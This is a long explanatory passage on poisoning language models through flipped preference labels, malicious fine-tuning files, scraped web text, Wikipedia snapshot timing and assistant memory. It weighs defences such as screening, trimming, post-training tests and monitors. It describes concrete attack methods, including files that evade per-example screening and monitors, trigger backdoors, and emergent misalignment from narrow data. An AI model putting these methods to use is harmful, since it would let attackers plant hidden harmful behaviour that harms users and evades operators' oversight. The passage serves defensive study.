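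| Is the attack possible? | Proved for the simplified models studied | Assumed, because the right pairs may not exist |

Flipping the label on a comparison also has more effect than adding the same comparison with a false label, because flipping removes an honest label too. If honest workers favour an answer by 60 labels to 40, an adversary can reverse the majority by flipping 11 of the 60, but would have to add 21 false labels to do the same.

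"Efficient" describes how the attack searches for flips, and the attack may still need many of them. The push *g* is a sum over all the comparisons, so if the operator doubles the dataset with similar honest comparisons, *g* and the minimum number of flips both roughly double. Both attacks also assume that the adversary knows the whole dataset, but a paid worker normally sees only their own assignments and can flip only those labels.

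### Training that limits the effect of flipped labels

Many training methods that tolerate false labels assume that the errors are random, but an adversary's lies are not. Fu and colleagues tested one such method, rDPO, against an attack that made a model less helpful or less safe when a trigger was present. The attack lowered the scores of models trained with rDPO by 28.6 points on average, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. Scores still fell by 22.7 points with the best method they tried, IPO, which reduces overfitting.

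In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a defence against deliberate flips, called Trim-K, which uses the same property as their attack. The operator chooses a number *K*, which should be at least the number of flipped labels. For each comparison, the operator calculates β‖*v*‖, the largest effect a flip could have, then deletes the *K* comparisons with the highest values and trains one model on the rest. A flip reverses the direction of *v* but does not change its length, so an adversary cannot hide a comparison from this rule by flipping its label. A softer version, Soft-Trim-K, keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

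The guarantee limits how far any set of up to *K* flips can move the average training step from what it would be on clean data. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, *K* is 100, the 100 largest possible effects average 1.0, and the next largest is 0.6. After trimming, 100 flips can shift the average step by at most 100 × 0.6/9,900, or about 0.006. Without trimming, they could shift it by 100 × 1.0/10,000, or 0.01.

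But deleting 100 comparisons, most of them probably honest, also changes the result. The general limit on that change is (100 × 0.6 + 100 × 1.0)/10,000, or 0.016, which brings the total to about 0.022. The same reasoning gives ordinary DPO, which has no defence, a limit of 0.01. In this general form, the guarantee with trimming is never better than the limit for ordinary DPO. Trimming helps only if the deleted comparisons affect honest training less than this worst case allows. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank the methods.

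They also prove a limit on how far the finished model can drift, however long training lasts. This overall limit equals the limit on each step divided by a measure of how sharply the training loss curves. That measure can be very small, which makes the overall limit very loose. The proof covers the simplified model described above and assumes that its weights stay within a bounded region.

In the main experiments, the researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons and measured how far the trained model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean data. When the flips targeted the comparisons with the largest possible effects, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the most favourable case for Trim-K, because it deletes exactly the comparisons the adversary changed. Under the researchers' own targeted attack, the divergence was 0.130 for DPO with an extra penalty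 for moving away from the starting model, and the best version of the defence, with the same penalty, reduced it only to 0.118.

The operator also has to guess *K*. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards honest data unnecessarily. Yang and colleagues found that the versions with the extra penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of labels were flipped. With fewer flips, the defence could distort the model more than the attack did, so an operator that expects 1% of its labels to be dishonest may be better off without it.

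## Customers who fine-tune a hosted model

A company can adapt a commercial language model with its own examples, perhaps to make a chatbot follow its house style or to sort insurance claims. The customer uploads a file of prompts and the answers it wants. The operator trains a copy of the model on the file, and the customer sends requests to that copy on the operator's servers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

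The customer supplies the whole fine-tuning file, so an adversarial customer can poison all of it. Contribution caps and voting among separately trained models do not help, because there are no honest contributors to outvote the adversary. But the damage is limited to that customer's copy of the model.

Fine-tuning services face two threats. The first is a malicious customer who wants a capable model without its safeguards, for example to get help with fraud. This customer knows what the training file does and which prompts bring out the harmful behaviour. The second is a poisoned file that an honest customer uploads unknowingly. A hired writer or a company that sells datasets may have poisoned it, or the poison could come from another model, since many customers build their files from a larger model's answers. An honest customer will cooperate with any check but does not know what to look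 for, and the people at risk are the customer's own users.

### How ten examples removed safeguards in 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured how much data a malicious customer needed. They fine-tuned two models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, making five passes over each training file. They then sent each model 330 other requests that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score.

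| Harmful examples in the file | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples weakened its safeguards and cost less than $0.20. Training on harmless files also weakened them, though less. After one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. A customer whose model fails a safety test may therefore have meant no harm.

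Both models are now obsolete. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* tells customers that ten examples are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. That may be true of teaching a house style, but the 2023 results suggest that a model's tendency to refuse requests was much easier to change than its style.

### Who can fine-tune now

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the platform. On 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from starting new jobs. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure, but the restrictions shut out attackers who would open a new account.

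Microsoft still offers fine-tuning of several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, and of open models such as Llama 3.3. It gave newcomers until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o. Within a customer's organisation, ordinary users can train a model, but only owners can deploy it. This gives an honest company a second check before deployment, but a malicious customer can hold both roles.

### Screening the examples

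The first defence is to check the file before training. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company scans files for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds content above a set severity. It then tells the customer which categories caused the failure and does not charge for the job. This helps honest customers correct their files, but it also lets an attacker revise a file and try again for free.

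A good screening tool catches openly harmful training examples. When Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's general moderation tool on their 100 harmful examples, it flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, given the policies and a scoring guide, flagged all 100. But Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, designed to make a model put obedience first. None of the screening tools flagged these, and after ten passes of fine-tuning on them, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful kind of answer to 87.3% of forbidden requests.

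Screening also has drawbacks. The operator has to inspect data that the customer may want to keep private, and a strict filter could reject a crisis charity's file because it discusses self-harm.

Even a perfect judge of single examples would miss some attacks. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built files in which every request was permissible and every answer was one the original model might have given. The harm lay in a pattern across the answers. Similarly, two traders might agree that "lovely weather" means buy and "nice day" means sell. Someone who overhears one remark has no reason to object, and could find the code only by comparing many remarks with the trades that followed.

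OpenAI's screening accepted the files. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of multiple-choice questions on a forbidden subject. Davies and colleagues also built a monitor that checked each exchange for policy violations, and it blocked at most 1.6% of the answers. Multiple-choice answers convey little information, so extracting long instructions this way would be slow. An operator could look for patterns by comparing examples, but honest customers' files have patterns too. A customer-service file, for instance, repeats the same few phrases thousands of times.

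### Narrow data that changes broad behaviour

Screening is also difficult because a file about one subject can change a model's behaviour on others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

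Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also found it after training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice and is also harder for a person to spot. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that OLMo 3 7B, an open model, gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time before training on wrong advice and more than 40% of the time afterwards.

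None of Microsoft's four screening categories obviously covers flawed code or bad advice about brakes. A screen that rejected all insecure code would also reject useful files, such as examples for a security course. Training on insecure code does not cause emergent misalignment when the users in the data request it for educational purposes, so the request matters as well as the code. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

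### Mixing in safety examples

An operator can add its own examples of harmful requests paired with refusals to every customer's file. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 of these safety examples to the 100 harmful examples reduced the rate of worst-scoring answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original model's 1.8%. With the Alpaca file, 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better. The researchers did not measure how much the added refusals interfered with the customer's own task.

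Ordinary data can also suppress emergent misalignment. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that, of six models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat, only one became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that further training on about 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured by their 44 test questions.

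But these tests may overstate the benefit. In 2026, Jan Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in harmless data suppressed misalignment on ordinary prompts, but the misalignment returned when a prompt contained cues from the original training data. Qi and colleagues had deliberately produced a similar result by adding a trigger to 100 harmful examples and mixing them with 100 refusals that lacked it. The model gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of requests without the trigger and 63.3% of requests with it. An operator that adds refusals to such a file could therefore help hide the backdoor.

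### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clean data can hide a backdoor, and it can also make poisoned examples more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that had almost no effect until the researchers added clean ones.

In the main experiment, the researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, all for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

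The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training does not explain the difference. A higher share of poisoned lists does not explain it either, because in a file of 30,000 lists, the effect was greatest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael always appears with the number task, so the training data do not show which of the two goes with German. Training tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and an ordinary chat does not involve that task. The clean examples show the task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is:

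*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)]

Here *P* and *N* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the name, respectively. As an illustration, the researchers set *a* to 50 and *c* to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. Adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, *L* cannot exceed about 6%, however much clean data the file contains.

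The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Qwen needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor, and replacing all the clean lists with general instructions stopped the model from learning it.

The German experiment relies on the poisoned lists coming from the same model that is being trained, but other experiments did not. In one, 600 outdated bird names made Qwen adopt a 19th-century persona in only 8% of its answers to Michael, and adding 20,000 current bird names raised this to 72%. In another, the poisoned examples showed an assistant exploiting flaws in how its work was graded, under an instruction to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples in the file were clean, 15.7% were misaligned, while answers under a normal instruction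 hardly changed.

The models were small, and the researchers built the poison themselves, mostly around a single name. Enough poison can also work without clean data, as 50,000 lists did on Gemma-3-4b. Still, the result matters to a customer who tests a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone. That model could behave normally, and the backdoor could appear only after the customer adds its own examples of the same task.

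Removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect in all nine versions of the German experiment that the researchers tried. They suggest that anyone who combines data from several sources should remove or standardise features that identify the source, such as a template or tag, but they have not tested this as a defence.

### Limiting how far the weights can move

An operator can also restrict how much training may change the model's weights. Many services, including Microsoft's, use *low-rank adaptation*, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition of rank 16 has two thin grids with 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. This saves computation but offers little protection. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues planted the backdoor in Gemma at every rank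 they tried, from 1 to 64.

Using smaller or fewer training steps does more to protect honest customers than to stop malicious ones. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on harmless data, larger steps generally did more damage to its safeguards. But their attack with ten harmful examples took only five steps. Microsoft also lets customers choose the step size and the number of passes, so a malicious customer can pick the settings that do the most damage.

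An operator could instead penalise any movement away from the original model, as preference tuning often does. A penalty strong enough to preserve every refusal might also prevent the model from learning the customer's task.

### Testing the tuned model before release

After training, OpenAI tests each model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and illicit advice, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and applies limits that customers cannot change. These tests measure the combined effect of the whole file, whereas a screen checks examples one at a time. They should easily catch a model that gives harmful answers to 90% of plain requests, whatever the file looked like. They also catch models whose safeguards honest customers have weakened by accident, and those customers must then revise their data and train again.

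The tests are much weaker against behaviour that depends on a trigger. The backdoored model, for example, failed on only 4.2% of plain requests. Models with the same score on a common test of emergent misalignment can also misbehave in different ways, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows.

The operator can examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity, linked to toxic characters, that distinguished the misaligned models they studied from the others. The pattern sometimes revealed misalignment before the test questions did.

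### Watching the model in use

Microsoft does not let customers download models they have fine-tuned through one of its services, so it can keep checking their requests and the models' answers after release. Monitoring has an advantage over testing before release, because an attacker who wants the harmful behaviour must eventually send the trigger. However, it requires a person or another model to read the customer's traffic, and the first harmful answers may get through before anyone reacts.

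Davies and colleagues tested a monitor that flagged anything suspicious. Against two older attacks, in which the customer and the model communicate in code, it blocked between 66% and 77% of the exchanges, because coded text looks odd. When they used the monitor against their own attacks, whose exchanges look ordinary, the models still answered at least 82% of the forbidden questions correctly. An operator would need to compare many exchanges from the same customer to have a better chance of catching these attacks.

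### Can testing the model replace checking the file?

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) compared the two approaches in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate eight maliciously tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each, and give each a risk score. Depending on the trial, it could read the training file, question the models before and after tuning, or run a standard set of 330 harmful requests. In some trials it could also adapt that set to the file, for example by adding a suspected trigger to every request. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models in which it caught the attack.

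| What the auditor could use | Caught with 1% false alarms | Caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| File, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| File, questions and adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools, including summaries of the file and code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With only 100 audits of harmless models, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a single mistake, so the figures in the middle column are rough. Even with the best result, a person would have to review each flagged job. If 20 of 10,000 training jobs were malicious, the auditor would catch about 11 and wrongly flag about 100 honest ones.

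The operator therefore needs to check the file as well as test the tuned model. A test finds a backdoor only if it includes the trigger or something close to it, and the file is usually the only place where the operator can find out what the trigger might be. Clarke and colleagues showed that the same examples can be almost harmless in one file and create a backdoor in another, so the operator also needs to test the model trained on the complete file, using names, instructions and formats taken from that file. An honest customer who has bought part of the data can also train one copy of the model with that part and one without it, then compare their answers to the same questions.

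## Web publishers and editors who poison scraped text

A fine-tuning customer adapts a model that the developer has already made by *pretraining* it on an enormous amount of text, most of it copied from the web. Most of the people who wrote that text never agreed to supply it. They include website owners, forum users, artists and the volunteers who edit Wikipedia. Because developers copy public pages without asking, anyone who can publish, edit or comment on a page is a data contributor.

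These contributors have less control than any described so far. They cannot choose which pages a developer will copy, and they may wait months to find out whether their text reached a model.

### From web page to training set

Most developers start from a crawl, a collection of pages that a program has visited and saved. Common Crawl, a free public one, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the training collection for the open OLMo models. A page then goes through several steps, and text can drop out at each:

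1. The crawler requests the page. It misses sites that block it, and a simple crawler also misses anything that loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts.
2. An extraction program strips out menus and other clutter and keeps the main text.
3. Basic rules discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols, or that come from blocked addresses.
4. A language filter discards pages in other languages.
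5. Another program removes duplicates.
6. A classifier scores each page for quality, and the developer discards those with low scores.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of an adversary's text would get into pretraining data. The adversary uses software to post comments across the web, as propagandists do on social media, without knowing which pages a developer will use. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers worked on saved copies. They looked for comments in 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, replaced any they found with poisoned ones and ran the pages through Dolma 3's tools.

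| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes the basic rules | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Multiplying these gives 0.13%, or about one page in 750 (the paper's introduction gives 0.15%). That is still about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3.

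The estimate could be too low because it counts every page without comments as a failure, and an adversary can skip those pages. Among pages with comments, about one in 25 reaches the training set, and among those in English, about one in ten does. The estimate could also be too high, because fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, and the researchers could not tell how many sites would have blocked or deleted the poison.

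The same method ruled out advertisements as a route. The researchers found more than a million advertising slots in the crawl but no advertiser's text in them, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Poisoned text in a training set matters only if there is enough of it to change the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much is enough for one simple backdoor. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

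The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured the effect by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model would be choosing between at each token. An increase of 50 makes text noticeably worse, and the trigger caused an increase of more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. Their share of the training text was:

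- Smallest model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%
- Largest model: 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The attack worked just as well even though the poisoned share of the data fell by a factor of about 22. The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share when the researchers taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. As with the poisoned votes on fake news, adding clean data did little to weaken the attack.

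This is probably because unpoisoned pages never contain the trigger and so cannot counteract it, and because larger models learn more from each example. Claims about a well-known company may be different, since the amount of unpoisoned text about it grows with the web.

Gibberish is also about the simplest behaviour an adversary could plant. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated one, such as an agent taking harmful actions only in certain situations, would need more documents. They did not give their pretrained models the safety training that commercial models receive before release, and they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They put the poison straight into the training set, so it never had to pass a filter. Their largest training set was also small by commercial standards. In a set of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents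 would make up about 0.000003%, far below any share they tested.

### What planted comments did to a model

Graf and colleagues had a subtler aim: to make a model favour one company over a rival. Their comments praised Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the adversary's choice than to the same statement with the company names swapped. The table shows the results for the largest model.

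| Poisoned share of tokens | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning on clean data removed most of the bias. The two or three points that remained could be chance, because each score covers only 20 test questions per pair of companies. The poisoned comments were laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers wrote them as ordinary prose, the largest model showed no bias after tuning.

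Before tuning, the number of poisoned tokens again seems to have mattered more than their share. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points. This is a single comparison between small models, but it suggests the count may matter even when unpoisoned text covers the same subject.

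The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest share of poison was 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length the researchers used. If one in 25 comments reaches the training set, the adversary would have to post about 250,000.

Graf and colleagues' more alarming estimate is that poisoning between 100,000 and a million pages would be enough to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. But the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used were long and mostly gibberish, while the comments averaged 37.5 words. Neither study tested whether 250 short comments would plant a backdoor.

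### Lapsed domains and encyclopedia snapshots

An adversary who posts comments can't be sure that a developer will download them. Two older attacks let an adversary know in advance what a developer will download, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that both were cheap.

The first attack uses lapsed domains. Many image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at those addresses. In 2023, anyone could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million, for at most $60 a year. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on it. The model then misclassified a chosen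 picture 60% of the time. They checked two of the collections for signs of this attack and found none.

The second attack relies on the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made twice a month at the time of the study. A false sentence that is online when its article is copied stays in that snapshot for good. The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an adversary could predict when it would reach each one. For example, if the last snapshot began at midnight and reached the article on owls at 09:20, a snapshot that begins at 02:00 should reach it at about 11:20, and the adversary edits the article shortly before then.

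These predictions were usually right to within half an hour, and volunteers took more than an hour to undo about a third of the edits they reverted. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an adversary could get false text into 6.5% of English articles, and into a median of 8.2% in other languages. They expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower.

Developers can defend against the first attack with cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file does. The publisher of a collection lists the hash of each original picture, and the download program discards any picture whose hash no longer matches. Six of the collections have since added hashes, and the most popular download program can now check them. Three collections published after the paper's first release still had none. This check also discards many harmless pictures, because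 websites often resize or compress images. Of 3.3 million pictures in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot so that trusted editors can correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits undone in time from 50% to 90%. The Wikimedia researchers they contacted acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. A delay doesn't help if no editor notices a false sentence, which is more likely in a rarely read article or a language with few editors.

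### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

Two campaigns that began in January 2026 openly try to poison AI systems. The first is Poison Fountain. Its organisers write on their website that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", as Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*. They give website owners links to hide in their pages. Crawlers that follow the links find an almost endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. The claim that the organisers work for major US AI companies comes from one anonymous source, who spoke to The Register.

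*Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for popular forum software, puts such links on every page it shows to visitors who have not logged in. By default, it also adds a notice telling crawlers to stay away from the poisoned pages, so only crawlers that ignore the notice collect the poison.

Landymore left open how many websites would join and whether AI companies could easily filter out the bad code. Souly and colleagues' result gives the campaign little support, because Poison Fountain has no trigger. It aims to make models worse in general, so its effect depends on how much buggy code it adds relative to all the legitimate code on the web. The poisoned code is also public, so a developer could collect samples and train a filter to recognise it.

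The second campaign is r/poisonai, a Reddit forum. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison, reports that it had 46,000 followers by August. Members post absurd stories written as news, such as a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* explains that members hope AI systems will repeat the stories, showing how readily these systems present falsehoods as fact. In June 2026, AI on the search engine DuckDuckGo told users that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June, a story the forum had spread along with the claim that Vice President Vance had bitten him.

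### A fooled search tool is not a changed model

The rabies story fooled a search tool, which looks up web pages when someone asks a question and has a model summarise them. A false page can therefore change the answer without changing the model. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, DuckDuckGo's answer cited a fake news article alongside an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said the tool had been "deliberately tricked", and it fixed the result without having to retrain a model. The models came from other companies, such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, as Dellinger (2026) notes in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*.

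Reports often confuse poisoned training data with false pages that a chatbot finds through search. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, treats the incident as data poisoning. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a fake ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. That is far too soon for a newly pretrained model, so the chatbots probably found the ranking through search.

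Researchers found that as few as 13 words in a user's post were often enough to manipulate the systems behind AI search, according to a 404 Media article quoted in *All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words*. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) describes how companies selling peptides have flooded a Reddit forum about biohacking to influence ChatGPT's and Google's answers.

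To show that a campaign changed a trained model, someone would have to question the model with search switched off and compare its answers with those of a version trained before the campaign. The reports on Poison Fountain and r/poisonai don't describe such a test. The rabies story may fail to mislead future models because its success drew news coverage calling it a hoax, and those models will train on that coverage too.

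An operator can remove a bad page from its search results within minutes, but if a falsehood is in the model's parameters, it may have to retrain the model. Text that an assistant stores in its memory outlasts one answer, but an operator can still delete it.

### Protest or sabotage?

Some people see poisoning as a protest against companies that take writing and pictures without consent or payment. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, cites an article on whether poisoning is a new form of civil disobedience, but finds it hard to see such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* calls the movement a protest and a genuine security concern, with a large risk of collateral damage.

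The case for protest is strongest for Nightshade, a University of Chicago program that artists run on their pictures before publishing them. It changes the pixels in ways people barely notice but that mislead a model in training. For example, a picture that still looks like a dog to a person can teach an image generator something false about what dogs look like. The artist deceives no human viewer, and the picture affects only models whose developers took it. Artists still recommend the program. *AI NEEDS OUR DATA TO SURVIVE* (SugarRhi~, 2026) lists it with a font that is meant to do the same for text.

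The argument against poisoning is that it can harm the model's users, who did not scrape the data. Someone who pays for an image generator may get worse pictures of dogs, and a programmer whose assistant learned from Poison Fountain may release software with a security flaw. The argument applies most clearly to r/poisonai, because a person who asks a search engine whether the president is alive has done nothing to the forum's members. Reddit has taken no action against the forum because it considers the posts "clearly satire", but a search summary can omit the context that makes the joke obvious.

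The campaigns also have different motives. Asking artists for permission and paying them would remove much of the reason to use Nightshade, but it would not satisfy Poison Fountain, whose stated complaint is that machine intelligence is dangerous, or a company that wants to sell peptides. An academic quoted by AdNews compares the forum's methods to those of brands that try to get AI systems to recommend them.

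### How well filtering works

A developer can give more weight to reputable sources, but the poison may come from someone who did not earn the site's reputation. An adversary can post a comment on a respected newspaper's page, or buy a lapsed domain that is still trusted because of its last owner. Capping the amount of text from each site would not stop an adversary who leaves one comment on each of thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately from the main text. This would block their attack, but it would also discard useful material, such as a reader's correction to a recipe or a fix for a software fault.

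Carlini and colleagues mention that developers could also accept a claim only if it appears on many unrelated websites. Like requiring agreement between users who rate answers, this would make attacks harder but discard rare knowledge.

Duplicate removal did not filter out the planted comments, because the tool compared whole pages and each comment was on a different page. Comparing paragraphs would catch the same comment posted 10,000 times, but an adversary could evade that check by having a language model reword every copy.

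Quality filters mostly assess how a page is written. One test comment claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, and the page containing it passed the filters easily. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 repeatedly revise comments to get past the filters, the comments did not survive significantly more often, perhaps because the rest of the page affects the result more than the comment does.

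Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how much poison survives this.

| Poison | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger for harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting therefore works well against the kind of document Souly and colleagues used but poorly against ordinary lies. Instruction tuning greatly reduced the effect of such lies in the small models, so the two defences may complement each other, though the researchers did not test them together.

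A researcher on the 250-document study told Fortune (2025) that AI companies should check their sources more carefully, filter more aggressively and test more thoroughly after training. He also pointed to preliminary evidence that further training on curated data helps. Testing can miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger, whereas training on clean data does not require knowing it. But the German backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had planted it, so a developer could not be sure when it had gone.

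Licensing data gives a developer a known supplier and a contract, but the supplier may not know who wrote the text. Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for its users' posts. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit asks an account to prove that a person runs it only if Reddit already suspects otherwise. The article puts the price of enough fake votes to get a planted post picked up by chatbots at about 40 cents. Reddit told AdNews that it uses AI to detect coordinated fakery and that recent improvements had caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. A buyer can easily exclude a forum called r/poisonai, but will find it harder to filter out a paid recommendation that reads like a satisfied customer's.

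## Users who write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants keep notes on what people tell them so that they do not have to start afresh in every conversation. The notes may hold a person's preferences, facts about their work or records of past tasks. A falsehood in the notes can affect answers for months without any retraining.

### How a stored entry reaches the prompt

A typical memory system works in four steps:

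1. During or after a conversation, the assistant writes a short entry.
2. A second model turns the entry into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a new request arrives, the system computes its embedding and finds the few entries most like it.
4. The system puts those entries in the prompt with the request, and the model answers.

The usual measure of likeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is:

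similarity = *a* · *b* / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and a request for a refund had the embedding (3, 4). An entry about refunds at (4, 3) would score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and an entry about opening hours at (4, −3) would score 0. An adversary therefore wants an entry that resembles other people's future requests.

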